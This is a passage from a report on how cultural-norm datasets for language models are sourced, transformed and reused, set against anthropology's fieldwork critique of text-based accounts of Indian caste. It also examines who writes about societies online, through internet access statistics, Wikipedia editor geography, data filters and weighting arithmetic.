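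Crowdworkers rated samples of the output for plausibility from 0 to 2, and the researchers encouraged them to search the web if they didn't know the answer. GPT-3's summaries averaged 1.50, while the original sentences averaged 1.21. The summaries may well be more accurate because they smooth out individual errors, but they may also just sound more sensible. Nguyen and colleagues warned against further use of CANDLE's output without a thorough review.

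Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built CultureAtlas in *No Culture Left Behind*, starting with Wikipedia pages on each country's holidays, dining etiquette, marriage customs and similar topics, and following links up to two steps away. They also translated the versions of these pages in each culture's main language into English, which neither CANDLE nor CultureBank did. From 907,000 sentences, a language model picked out 127,000 that stated something general about a society, and about 21,000 of those were relevant to breaking a norm. The model also rewrote sentences so that they made sense out of context.

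CultureAtlas is the best of the three at recording who a norm applies to and where. It has fields for region, ethnicity, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation, so an entry can specify that in southern China, married people typically give red envelopes to unmarried people at New Year. It is probably the worst at recording disagreement. Fung and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because its editors argue back and forth "to strip away controversies until common ground is reached". The editors have therefore removed much of the disagreement about a custom before the researchers download the page.

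They also needed false statements to test whether a model could tell true customs from invented ones. A language model made some up, such as a Bhutanese tradition of ceremonial robes woven with threads that monks have blessed. They used GPT-4 to remove the absurd ones and a web search to check that no page supported the rest. The search would miss an invented custom that people really follow but nobody has described online. That custom would be labelled false, and a model that knew it was real would be marked wrong. The risk is probably small for any single item, because a made-up custom is rarely a real one. In a small check, five judges confirmed 93.2% of the true statements and 92.0% of the false ones.

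Some newer projects don't use web pages at all. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) treats language models as the archive and extracts cultural knowledge they absorbed in training. Nguyen and colleagues had considered this approach for CANDLE and objected that nobody can trace the resulting statements to a particular source.

### How 610 norms reached a 2026 model

A norm statement can pass through several datasets after it leaves the page where it first appeared. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to state norms as part of the NORMCRAFT project. Its norms come from PACT, a test published five months earlier in *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026). PACT tests whether a model favours a local custom or a person's conflicting preference. Its customs come from CultureAtlas and *NormAd* (2024), a set of short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The norms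 in *NormAd* come from the Cultural Atlas, which is a separate project from CultureAtlas.

Borah and colleagues first discarded 6,868 of the 10,875 CultureAtlas entries (63%) because they were factual, historical, vague or otherwise not something a person could choose to do or not do. CultureAtlas includes, for example, the statement that Shanghainese pronouns don't distinguish gender. NormAd supplied 2,633 stories, each with a rule of thumb and a label for whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. For the 815 stories labelled neutral, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to infer the likely norm.

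GPT-4o restated every custom in at most 22 words, which leaves little room for regions, social classes or exceptions. Qualifiers can also disappear when a custom becomes an answer option for models taking the test. In an example from the prompt, the custom "In India, guests often wait for the host before beginning the meal" is matched with the option "Wait for the host to begin before eating," which drops "often" and turns a description of what some guests do into an instruction.

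Four annotators checked 200 of the finished scenarios and found nearly all of them clear and the personal preferences plausible. The researchers did not ask them whether the customs were real. A separate survey of 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States came closer by asking what they would do in a scenario and what would be socially appropriate. Respondents agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms look more negotiable. This seems plausible, and that negotiability is hard to convey in 22 words.

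Zhang and colleagues took about 6,500 different norm statements from PACT and trained on 610 of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training scenarios from these statements. Of the 1,290 resulting examples, 519 originate from NormAd and 771 from CultureAtlas.

Zhang and colleagues were careful in many ways, such as removing 14 examples that concerned statutes or administrative rules instead of social norms, and reporting that 19 of the final answers still contain the researchers' own phrase "the seed", meaning the original statement. But models from the same family as the one that wrote the examples reviewed them, and they checked whether each example was faithful to its source statement. An example that faithfully reflected a wrong statement therefore passed. None of the checks involved asking anyone in the 124 countries and regions whether people there follow the norm.

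By this point, a Wikipedia editor's sentence could have passed through three research teams and at least three language models, each of which may well have performed competently.

### What the improvement is measured against

On 483 SafeWorld questions about culture, Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the small answering model directly, on example answers to the training scenarios. Supplying it with norms from the norm-stating model worked much better:

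| Measure | Fine-tuned directly | Supplied with norms | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: answers with at least one claim that matches the reference norm | 58.8% | 76.8% | 18.0 |
| Faithfulness: average share of an answer's claims about norms that match | 39.1% | 53.2% | 14.1 |

If an answer makes four claims about local norms and two match the reference, it scores 50% on Faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues point out that an unmatched claim isn't necessarily false, since the reference may not include it.

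So the gains depend on how good the reference norms are. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-turbo to write 100 norms and legal rules for each of the 50 most populous countries, and later more for particular regions and ethnic groups. Other models checked them against web pages, and annotators from a range of countries, recruited through a crowdwork site, made the final decision. The annotators are an important safeguard, and better than anything in NORMCRAFT's own training data. But they could only accept or reject what a language model had written, and the models being tested learned from much the same web, so part of their agreement with the test may be circular.

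Two further results make the gains look less impressive. When Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the norms without any special training, Coverage rose to 84.3%, though Faithfulness was lower at 49.4%. Two people who scored a sample of 50 questions by hand confirmed a large gain in Coverage over direct fine-tuning, but they gave the highest scores to the untrained version of the norm-stating model, with three examples in its prompt. It scored 75% for Coverage and 47.6% for Faithfulness, compared with 73% and 45.8% for the trained version. With only 50 questions, those differences could easily be chance, but they do suggest that the 1,290 training examples may add little to what a modern model can do with three examples.

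### The same norms in new datasets

NormAd and SafeWorld recur throughout this research. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) gathered 1,636 norms from three older collections: 725 from NormAd, 734 from a test called CulturalBench and 177 from FORK, a small test about food customs. Language models turned these norms into 4,192 everyday problems for a character to solve. The researchers used most of the problems to train a *reward model*, a program that scores other models' answers so that developers can train those models to score higher, and set aside 222 as a test.

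A NormAd entry was originally information about what people in some country do. CRISP reuses these entries to grade answers. An evaluating model scores each answer with the relevant norm provided, and the reward model learns from those scores. An answer that goes against the norm is likely to score badly, even if many people in that country would have given it. Yuan and colleagues found good agreement between the evaluating model's scores and those of human raters, which shows that the scores are consistent but doesn't show that the norms are accurate.

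Zhang and colleagues also tested NORMCRAFT on 1,885 questions from CultureBank, using its entries as the correct answers. More than half of those entries come from TikTok comments, the latest of which date from August 2023.

Agreement among projects that rely on the same collection is weaker evidence than it looks. If NormAd had a custom wrong, NORMCRAFT could learn the mistake as a norm and CRISP could reward it. A developer who consulted both might then think two independent projects had confirmed it.

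Reuse can also correct mistakes. In *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) took norms from NormAd, CulturalBench and SafeWorld and made pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as a plate with four fish and a plate with three (in Japanese, the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death"). They recruited 212 people from the 16 countries concerned to label each picture as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral. The annotators could reject the label that the norm implied, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which a majority agreed, 3,272 of 8,456. Some pairs were dropped because the pictures were poor, so the share dropped isn't an error rate for the norms.

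For their training set of 64,000 pictures, Yerukola and colleagues went back to CANDLE.

The annotators could correct a label that was wrong for their country, but they could not add a norm that the older collections had missed, because nobody had made a picture of it.

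## What anthropology learned when fieldwork challenged texts

Anthropologists once worked much as CANDLE does, by sorting through descriptions that other people had written for their own purposes. James Frazer's *The Golden Bough* (1890) compared magic and religion around the world using reports from missionaries, officials and travellers. Critics called this armchair anthropology. Some scholars did travel, but they worked through interpreters and rarely mixed with the people they described.

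Malinowski began in a similar way, lodging with a missionary on his first field trip in the mid-1910s and making daily visits to a village whose language he didn't speak. Later, in the Trobriands, he pitched his tent among the houses and learned the language. He often gets too much credit for fieldwork, which Alfred Haddon in England and Franz Boas in the United States had promoted before him, but his version became the standard. Anthropologists call it *participant observation* because the researcher joins in daily life while recording it.

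By staying longer, Malinowski also learned why Kima'i had died. A missionary writing to Frazer might have passed on only the first story, that Kima'i fell from a palm tree, and Frazer would not have learned that incest was involved.

### India in books and in villages

In India, textual study and fieldwork clashed directly because scholars had a huge body of old texts to draw on. The sociologist Jodhka reviews the clash and what followed in *From "Book-view" to "Field-view"*. The *book view* was the picture of Indian society that scholars took from classical Hindu scriptures. The *field view* came from anthropologists who lived in villages. Jodhka also discusses the picture that British colonial officials gave in their reports.

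Scholars took the *varna* scheme from ancient scriptures written by upper-caste authors. The scheme sorts Hindus into ranks: Brahmins (priests and scholars), then rulers and warriors, then traders, then a broad class of working castes, with the "untouchable" castes below these. Colonial officials such as Charles Metcalfe, who called the villages "little republics", added the idea that each village was a self-sufficient community that never changed.

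Jodhka argues that this idea suited the British, because if villagers had never cared who ruled India, the British could replace the previous rulers without disturbing anyone. The idea survived even though the officials' own surveys contradicted part of it. The village councils they expected to find turned out to be councils of particular castes, usually the dominant one. Karl Marx and the legal historian Henry Maine both used the colonial reports, and Gandhi's picture of simple village life owed a lot to them too. The three agreed on very little else, but their agreement about the Indian village was weaker confirmation than it might have seemed, because they had relied on much the same source, as NORMCRAFT and CRISP did when they both took norms from NormAd.

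In the 1950s and 1960s, dozens of anthropologists each picked a village and typically stayed for a year or two. M. N. Srinivas worked in a village he called Rampura, near the southern Indian city of Mysore. André Béteille worked further south, in a Tamil village he called Sripuram.

Fieldworkers found that people in villages went by *jati*, the local castes within which people marry, much more than by varna. Srinivas reported that the ranking was fairly fixed only at the top, where the Brahmins were, and at the bottom, where the Harijans were (Gandhi's name for the "untouchable" castes, now dated; many people prefer Dalits). The castes in between argued about who ranked higher. A caste could rise by adopting the customs of higher castes if it had land or numbers and the dominant caste didn't stop it. People justified claims to higher rank in religious terms, which concealed how much land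 had mattered.

Oscar Lewis, an American anthropologist, compared two northern villages. In one, the Brahmins, the priestly caste, owned the land, and the traditional order held. In the other, a farming caste called the Jats owned the land, and the Brahmins, most of whom were their tenants, were subservient to them. The scriptures were therefore a decent guide to villages where Brahmins owned the land, but a reader could not tell from the scriptures which villages those were.

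The same is true of individual rules. According to The Caravan's *Seeing Like a Sociologist* (2016), Srinivas's own Brahmin ancestors, like countless other Brahmins, quietly broke the laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu code, by working the land alongside their tenants. In Sripuram, however, Béteille found that the written ban on Brahmins using the plough still mattered and made Brahmin landowners depend on other castes.

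### Where the fieldworker slept

The fieldworkers had their own bias, which began with where they stayed. In most villages only the richer upper-caste landowners had room for a guest. Fieldworkers also usually entered a village through its leaders, who came from the same castes.

Srinivas arrived in Rampura in January 1948. He was a Brahmin from a landowning family whose ancestral village was less than ten miles away, and the villagers treated him accordingly. He lived in a high-caste area, and all his friends in the village were from the higher castes. When he collected genealogies and a household census, he left out the Harijan ward because he thought he should approach Harijans only through the headman. He later wrote that "mine was a high caste view of village society".

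Being Indian hadn't made Srinivas an insider. In a passage quoted in The Caravan's *Uncivilising the Mind* (2021), he recalled having his first culture shocks as a boy, in a colony of shepherds about fifty yards behind his family's house in Mysore. In a dataset that recorded only his nationality, he would have counted as a native informant on both his family's street and the shepherds'.

Béteille was not a Brahmin, but the Brahmins of Sripuram let him live in their street on the understanding that he would behave more or less like one. The village had over 300 houses, but his neighbours counted only about a hundred because to them "the village" meant their own street. They gave this count sincerely, so asking more of them would only have produced more agreement on the wrong number. Harijans took Béteille for a Brahmin and were suspicious when he visited, and some believed that a Brahmin in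 the house brought bad luck. Tenants didn't always speak freely in front of their landlords, and the landlords resented him seeing tenants alone. Béteille thought living in the Brahmin street was bound to have limited his insights, according to The Wire's obituary, *Andre Beteille (1934-2026)*.

Joan Mencher chose to spend more time among Harijans, and most of those she knew talked about caste in terms of who employed whom and who had the power to punish. She never heard them justify inequality by appealing to Hindu religion or social harmony, as others did. Many anthropologists had instead described the castes of a village as serving one another. William Wiser wrote in the 1930s, "Each in turn is master. Each in turn is servant," and Srinivas also stressed how much the castes depended on each other.

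Her informants also had a point of view, and people with a grievance may play it up to a sympathetic visitor. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, too. F. G. Bailey criticised the talk of harmony but accepted that the castes depended on one another. He objected that only the dominant caste could enforce its side of the bargain. A Brahmin and a Harijan might therefore have given an anthropologist the same list of rules but disagreed about why people kept them and whether anyone at the bottom wanted them kept. The list might be enough for the first of the report's four premises, that lived norms leave a trace, but the disagreement matters more for the fourth, that lived norms are a fit standard for an AI.

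Fieldwork also left gaps in what was known about women, since most of the anthropologists were men. One who worked in Kashmir could meet only young girls and fairly old women. When another asked women about their future, they said they didn't know or told him to ask their husbands. K. Ishwaran nevertheless wrote that women in the village he studied did not feel themselves "to be ill-treated". Jodhka thinks such judgements came from male informants.

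### The same village sixty years later

In January 2008, 29 anthropology students went to live for about a month in Srinivas's village, whose real name is Kodagahalli. In *Revisiting Srinivas's 'Remembered Village'*, Wouters and Subba describe what they found.

Srinivas had called relations between the castes cooperative. But Ramanma, a Harijan in his eighties who had been a bonded servant in the 1940s, remembered being beaten when he didn't finish his work on time. He had to squat before his master with his head almost on the ground. He could wear only black clothes, and he wasn't allowed to wear sandals or use the main street.

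This is one man's memory after sixty years, so it deserves some suspicion, but Srinivas's book is also partly a work of memory. In 1970 an arsonist's fire destroyed all three copies of his processed notes, and he wrote most of *The Remembered Village* (1976) from memory, although his original diaries had survived in Delhi. The book also contains evidence that supports Ramanma, and its general description is gentler than Srinivas's own observations. He recalled waking to the sound of the headman abusing his servants, and the more he watched them, the more wretched he thought their condition was.

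By 2008 untouchability was illegal and most villagers condemned it. Upper-caste villagers, especially the educated ones, were quick to say it belonged to the past. Some college students from the dominant caste offered to help with the census in the Harijan ward and entered the houses there without apparent reluctance. This was a real change, since upper-caste villagers had rarely set foot in the ward in 1948. But the village barber still refused to cut Harijans' hair, so they usually had to go to the nearest town. After a Harijan interpreter had waited on the veranda of an upper-caste house, a woman came out with a bucket of water to purify the spot where he had squatted.

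Statements about untouchability collected from the educated residents of Kodagahalli would have shown the professed norm. The lived norm was easier to see at the tea stalls, where higher-caste customers sat on benches and drank from glasses while Harijans stood outside with disposable plastic cups.

An observer could misread even the cups. A baker from Kerala who had opened a shop a few months earlier served everyone in plastic cups, perhaps for business reasons or because he couldn't tell customers' castes. Most customers didn't mind, but a few high-caste ones insisted on a glass, and the baker hurried to a nearby teashop to borrow some.

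### Thick description

A photograph of two men holding plastic cups, one at the tea stall and one at the bakery, wouldn't show that only one of the cups was an insult. The anthropologist Geertz (1973) made the same point in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys briefly close their right eyes, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the wink. A *thin description* records in every case that a boy closed his eye, while a *thick description* explains what he was doing, which depends on a code that the people around him share. Geertz thought that ethnography, the anthropologist's written account of a people, consisted of thick description.

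He also rejected a view that resembles the thinking behind many norm datasets. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough had defined a society's culture as whatever one must know or believe to act in a way its members accept. On that view, describing a culture means writing out its rules, and anyone who followed them could pass for a native. Geertz called the result "an ethnographic algorithm". One worry was that such rules might reproduce people's behaviour without matching what people think. A developer could reasonably reply that a chatbot only needs to behave acceptably. That may be true of greetings and table manners, but it is less convincing at the tea stall, where a rule that perfectly reproduced everyone's behaviour would keep the Harijans outside.

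Geertz admitted a limitation of thick description when he wrote that an anthropologist's data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what they are up to. His example is a story that an informant in Morocco told him in 1968 about events in 1912. Berber raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen, who went with an armed party from an allied tribe to claim compensation, as custom allowed, and came back with sheep. The French, who had recently taken control and abolished the trade pacts behind this custom, thought he was helping rebels. They accused him of spying, jailed him and took the sheep. Readers know about these events from a decades-old memory that Geertz wrote down and chose to print.

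Clifford and Marcus (1986), in *Writing Culture*, took this much further. Clifford's introduction starts with photographs of anthropologists writing, including one of Malinowski at a table in his tent while some Trobrianders watch from outside. That photograph was not published until 1983, which Clifford saw as typical of a discipline that tended to present fieldwork as direct experience and paid little attention to the writing. The contributors thought that descriptions of cultures were constructed, and that power and literary convention helped shape them. Readers therefore get the field view, like the book view, through a text that somebody wrote.

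Fieldwork and texts are not equally unreliable. Someone could walk around Sripuram and count the houses, and the students in Kodagahalli could compare Srinivas's account with what they saw and with what Ramanma remembered. *Writing Culture* gives readers good reason to ask who wrote an account and what that person left out, but checking the account is still worthwhile.

### Thick description for chatbots

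Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, want developers to apply Geertz's idea to language models. They object that most work on cultural alignment reduces culture to facts or survey answers and then scores models on how well they match. They propose that models should produce *thick outputs*, answers that reflect the deeper meaning of a situation. They set three necessary conditions:

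- The model has an adequate picture of one limited cultural context, chosen to fit its intended use.
- It can produce answers with layers of cultural nuance.
- Its answers fit the context and intent that the user's question expresses or implies.

They conclude that cultural alignment is a property of a particular exchange between a user and a model, so a single score for a whole model can't measure it. This correction is useful because the same advice about clocks could suit one Taiwanese customer and annoy another.

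*Too Much Alignment* is a position paper and reports no experiment. It recommends feedback from culturally diverse users, ethnographic study of how people use AI in real settings, and repeated testing. It doesn't specify who should judge the answers, how many judges to use, or what to do when they disagree. Nor does it explain how to tell a thick answer from the merely knowledgeable-sounding ones that language models are very good at producing.

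The village studies suggest that the choice of judges would matter most. Orlowski and colleagues want a chatbot to convey the implicit meanings behind respect and hierarchy. Suppose the headman of Rampura and one of his servants had each asked it how a servant should behave at a festival. If its answers had to fit the context and intent behind each question, the headman might have received a subtle account of everyone's proper place, and he would probably have rated it highly. Ramanma might have seen the same account as a justification for forbidding him to wear sandals. The proposal contains no rule for choosing between their judgments.

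### Whether the archive could replace web text

If fieldwork captures much that web pages miss, developers might use existing ethnographies instead of web text. The electronic Human Relations Area Files database has a large collection of ethnographic texts from around the world. Someone would still have to extract norms from hundreds of thousands of pages, a task suited to a language model.

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (January 2026). They gave seven language models 567 excerpts from the database, each describing a ritual, from 73 cultures. The models had to mark which of 121 features each ritual had, such as dancing, fasting or fear. For 115 of the features, they compared the models' answers with an existing dataset coded almost entirely by one expert. For the other six, which concerned people moving or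 making sounds in unison, two people coded each excerpt separately and then resolved their disagreements.

They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's "present" marks that were right with the share of truly present features it found. On the 115 features, the best model averaged 0.41. On average, about 36% of its "present" marks for a feature were right, and it found about 64% of the cases where the feature was present. On the six features, the best average was 0.54.

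The best models did well on features the text stated outright, such as the ritual being a funeral, but badly on those that needed interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. Most of them also tended to report features that weren't there, while the human coders more often missed ones that were.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and two were tiny even then. The researchers gave them no worked examples or special training. A current model would very likely score higher, so the figures are a poor guide to what a developer could do now.

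The disagreement among people is harder to remove through engineering. The two coders averaged 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.92 on singing in unison but only 0.25 on other movements in unison. The models also tended to do worse on features that people disagreed about, although six features are too few to establish a pattern. Nearly all the answers for the 115 features came from one expert, so another expert might have accepted some of the models' "mistakes".

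Six of the models read the excerpts. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, could search the web but received only the names of the ritual and the culture and the details of the book. Its best average was 0.23 on the 115 features and 0.34 on the other six. It may have searched badly, but the result suggests that much of what these ethnographies contain was not easy to find online. It did significantly better on European rituals than on those from anywhere else, which Goodall and colleagues attribute to richer online sources.

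Perfect reading still wouldn't bring the archive up to date. The year of publication made no measurable difference to the models' scores, so they seem to have coped with old books about as well as with newer ones. But a model that read a 1948 account of Rampura flawlessly would learn that Harijans are landless labourers. By 2008 some were teachers and train conductors, and one or two families owned so much land that they hired upper-caste labourers. (Those labourers generally brought their own lunch, because they wouldn't accept food from a Harijan employer. The archive would have been right about that.)

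Ethnographers have also tended to be outsiders. Goodall and colleagues note that they concentrate on behaviour that outsiders find irrational or puzzling, and comments tagged #cultureshock have drawn a similar complaint. This makes the archive a poor replacement for web text. It is still a valuable check on it, because an ethnography usually identifies its author and dates its observations, and often records what happened when somebody broke a rule.

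### What applies to web text

The book view of caste relied on varna, which was tidy, easy to write down and repeated for centuries. That didn't make it a good guide to who deferred to whom in a particular village. A custom that appears on a thousand web pages may have spread for the same reasons, so its frequency online doesn't establish that people follow it.

Srinivas and Béteille were careful observers who spent many months in their villages, but their lodgings still affected whom they could talk to. Collecting more accounts from people in similar lodgings wouldn't have fixed this. Likewise, collecting more posts from the same kind of writer won't help a developer. CultureBank's form had no field for the writer's own background, so it would have stored the Brahmins' count of a hundred houses as a fact about Sripuram.

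Written accounts can also change the people they describe. Kantowsky argues that the colonial picture of a rigid caste system was a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that Indian society finally took the shape its rulers had wanted to see. If that is even partly right, a wrong account can become more accurate because powerful people act on it.

The comparison only partly holds, because upper-caste men had a near monopoly on writing scripture, whereas a Harijan with a phone can post about the tea stall. That leaves open whether enough people in that position do post, and whether a search would find them. The web may even have an advantage over the anthropologist's visit, since a tenant who kept quiet in front of his landlord might write frankly under a false name, with neither the landlord nor a Brahmin-looking stranger present.

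Fieldworkers can notice things that nobody meant to tell them. Srinivas's hosts had good reason to describe their village as harmonious, but he still heard the headman shouting at his servants in the morning. The headman would presumably have left the shouting out of a post about his village. Researchers who follow an online community for months can sometimes catch its members off guard too, but a program that collects single comments can't.

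## Who writes about a society online: elites and emigrants

A tenant who wants to write frankly about his landlord online needs a phone, a connection he can afford and the habit of writing for strangers. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates in its latest figures, released on November 3, that 6.3 billion people use the internet, or 76% of the world's population, and 2 billion don't (ITU, 2026).

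People who are offline differ from people who are online in ways that could easily affect which norms they follow. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside, 79% among men and 74% among women, and 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else. An old woman in a village in a low-income country belongs to the less connected group in all four comparisons, yet she may be the person her neighbours consult about how to hold a funeral.

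For a developer who wants the norms of Denmark, these figures do little to weaken the second premise, that the people who write resemble the people whose norms the developer wants. But in low-income countries, about two-thirds of people can't have posted anything themselves, and many of the rest probably read more than they write. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, three times the level widely considered affordable.

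### Who edits Wikipedia's pages about poorer countries

Wikipedia is useful for studying who writes because researchers can estimate where its editors live. *Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (Graham, Straumann and Hogan, 2015) mapped its edits from 2001 to February 2013 and examined about 708,000 articles that referred to places, in 44 language versions. Oxford University's *Study maps how the world view is ‘shaped by Wikipedia editors…’* (2015) summarises the results. Nearly half of all the edits came from the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany and Italy. The Netherlands had more editors than all of Africa.

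People often write about the places around them. *Not at Home on the Range* (2019) cites an earlier finding that over a quarter of the edits to English Wikipedia's articles about places came from within 100 km of the place. But local participation varies widely by region. Oxford Internet Institute's *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia* (2014) reports that about 75% of the edits to articles about Europe, North America and Oceania came from within the same region, compared with around 25% for each of Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The institute's *Informational Magnetism on Wikipedia* (2015) notes that even this figure overstates local participation in most of Sub-Saharan Africa, because a few unusual cases raise the region's share.

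Wikipedia editors in poorer places often write about richer ones, especially editors in the Middle East and North Africa. Editors in Sub-Saharan Africa made 67% of their edits within their own region, but they were so few that outsiders still wrote most of Wikipedia's content about it. Articles about poorer countries also cite fewer local sources, so even a local editor may be paraphrasing a foreign book. *Not at Home on the Range* reports that rural places have less locally written content than cities, even per head.

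These figures are old, but a newer one suggests the gap hasn't closed. In August 2025 Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the news site SciDev.Net that only 2% of editors are from Africa, a continent with nearly a fifth of the world's people. Around 10% of Wikipedia's articles are about Africa, according to the same report, *African science and tech ‘missing’ from Wikipedia* (2025).

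All this is indirect evidence about norms. The researchers counted edits to articles about places, and an article about a river in Kenya has little to do with how Kenyans treat their in-laws. The outside editors also include both someone in Ohio who fixes punctuation and a Kenyan nurse in Leeds who might know a great deal about Kenyan family norms.

### Language, filters and search ranking

Suppose a shopkeeper in Addis Ababa has an internet connection and writes about how her neighbours organise a funeral. She would most naturally write in Amharic, so *CANDLE* and *CultureBank*, two of the collections of norms described earlier, would have missed her account because they used only English text. English Wikipedia was the largest edition, with 38.4% of all edits, when *Understanding Editing Behaviors in Multilingual Wikipedia* (2015) appeared, but articles about local places and events mostly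 exist only in the local languages. A project that reads only English therefore misses much of what residents wrote about home.

Reading the local language helps, but some of the people who write in it live elsewhere. *Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity* (2011) estimated where editors lived from the times of day they edited. It attributed only about 45% of edits, apparently those to the Persian edition, to Iran. Some of the other edits probably came from Afghanistan, where many people speak a variety of Persian, but Iranians abroad must have made many of them.

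Outsiders can also take over a small Wikipedia edition. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) cites Scots Wikipedia as a case where a larger community overshadowed local contributors.

Machine translation has made this easier. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) studies WikiVault, a tool that Korean editors use to turn English Wikipedia articles into Korean ones with a language model. The tool carries over the original editors' choices about what to include and how to arrange it. One Korean editor thought the English article on Malaysia was well written, but said it might differ from how Malaysians see their own country. Another had to correct the names of people and places in Central Asia because the English edition used spellings derived from Russian. Even with attentive editors, a developer who turns to Korean Wikipedia for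 a Korean view of Malaysia might now be reading an American or British one.

If the shopkeeper instead mixes English and Amharic on one page, the page may never be used to train a model. Before training, developers filter web pages to remove junk and keep the languages they want. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten such filters on websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page, to find out whose writing each filter removed. A filter can remove some groups' writing more often than others' without any rule about those groups. Some filters treat each page as being in a single language, and can therefore remove English text from parts of the world where English isn't the main language. Filters that score "quality" rate certain topics higher, so they remove the pages of some occupations more often than others.

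A model that searches the web to answer a user faces another obstacle. Graham's *Digital Hegemonies* (2017) describes a study he did with Andrea Ballatore and Shilad Sen of where Google's results come from. Local sources produced a far larger share of the visible content about wealthy, well-connected countries than about poor ones. Dempsey's *Digital Hegemony* quotes their finding that the United States supplied over half of the first page of results for 61 countries. The study used searches for capital cities, and the exact figure is out of date because Google has changed its ranking many times since. The shopkeeper's page would still have to compete with foreign travel sites that have a paragraph on Ethiopian funerals.

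### How posting rates distort a count

Unequal access makes web text misrepresent a society's norms when groups differ both in what they do and in how often they write about it. If everyone follows the same norm, such as rich and poor Taiwanese all avoiding giving clocks as gifts, it makes no difference which of them post.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 800 follow norm A and 200 follow norm B. If 1% of norm A's followers and 10% of norm B's each post once about their norm, there are 8 posts about A and 20 about B. Norm A then appears in 8 of the 28 posts, or about 29%, although 80% of the district follows it.

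More generally, if a share *p* of the people follow norm A and post at a rate *a*, while everyone else follows norm B and posts at a rate *b*, the share of posts that support A is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. A developer who collected posts from a thousand such districts would get 28,000 posts, and norm A would still appear in 29% of them.

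Later steps can make this worse. *CultureBank*'s summariser had instructions to keep only the dominating opinion, so it would have recorded norm B from these 28 posts. In a district half the size, norm A would have had 4 posts, one too few to be kept as its own cluster. Similar arithmetic underlies the Wikipedia figures. Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa* notes that people in the region make so few edits that a fairly small number from outside can outnumber them.

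Pollsters correct for groups that seldom answer by giving more weight to the members who do. Here, each post for norm A would stand for 100 people and each post for norm B for 10. That gives 800 people for norm A and 200 for norm B, which returns norm A to 80%. But to choose those weights, the developer must already know how often each norm's followers post, and knowing that would make the posts largely unnecessary.

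The developer therefore has to derive the weights from other available data. Suppose all the followers of norm A live in villages and all the followers of norm B live in the town. A census gives the number of villagers and townspeople. If each post also shows where its writer lives, the developer can weight the posts by residence and get the right answer.

Weighting stops working if the villagers who post are unlike their neighbours. Suppose four villagers picked up norm B at university in the capital, and all four post, along with four villagers who follow norm A. Almost 80% of the district still follows norm A, but after weighting, the posts count as 400 people for norm A and 600 for norm B, so the majority's norm looks like a minority's. Weighting also magnifies errors. Each village post stands for 100 people, so if a program misclassifies one joke as sincere, the result moves by ten percentage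 points.

If no villager posts, there are no village posts to weight, and the dataset will contain 20 posts that all agree on norm B. A developer who looked only at the posts would probably take this for a consensus. The developer could learn from the census that the villagers exist, but not what their norms are. The web may contain a townsman's account of what villagers do, which would put the villagers in roughly the same position as the Harijans of Rampura when Srinivas's upper-caste friends described the village to him.

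### An audit of cultural benchmarks

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2026, first posted in 2025), AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues looked for problems of this kind in benchmarks that measure a model's cultural competence. They chose well-known benchmarks by hand and compared how each one defined and collected culture with how anthropologists think about it. They identified six recurring limitations and marked which benchmarks had each one. The paper's text refers to 20 benchmarks, but its table lists 21, and the counts below come from the table.

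| Limitation | What the designers do | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Rely on sources that mostly reflect Western, male, urban and digitally literate users | 20 of 21 |
| Nation-state as culture | Treat a country's borders as the borders of a culture | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | Let a few people stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Reduce moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
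| Assumed consensus | Treat the majority's answer as the correct one | 6 |
| Lack of context | Remove the circumstances that a norm depends on | 4 |

Of the 21 benchmarks, all but CuLEmo, a test about emotions, are marked for platform bias. The marked ones include *NormAd*, CulturalBench and what appears to be CultureAtlas, and later projects have taken norms from all three.

The figure "20 of 21" is a qualitative judgement. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not measure who wrote the material in each benchmark, and they say that they don't claim a representative sample. They also left out some datasets that had made progress on these problems, such as PRISM. Some of the marks in their table are hard to follow. They criticise the BBQ benchmark in the text for presenting stereotypes without their social history, but they don't mark it for lack of context in the table. *NormAd* has no mark for treating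 countries as cultures, although it assigns its norms to 75 countries. Another reader could reasonably have filled in the table differently, but would probably not have found platform bias to be rare.

The audit also mentions a partial remedy, a method called FLEAD, which models each annotator's perspective separately so that a majority vote doesn't erase minority views. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the method is limited because datasets rarely record much about their annotators and because communities without internet access aren't in the data.

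### Whose etiquette is in NormAd

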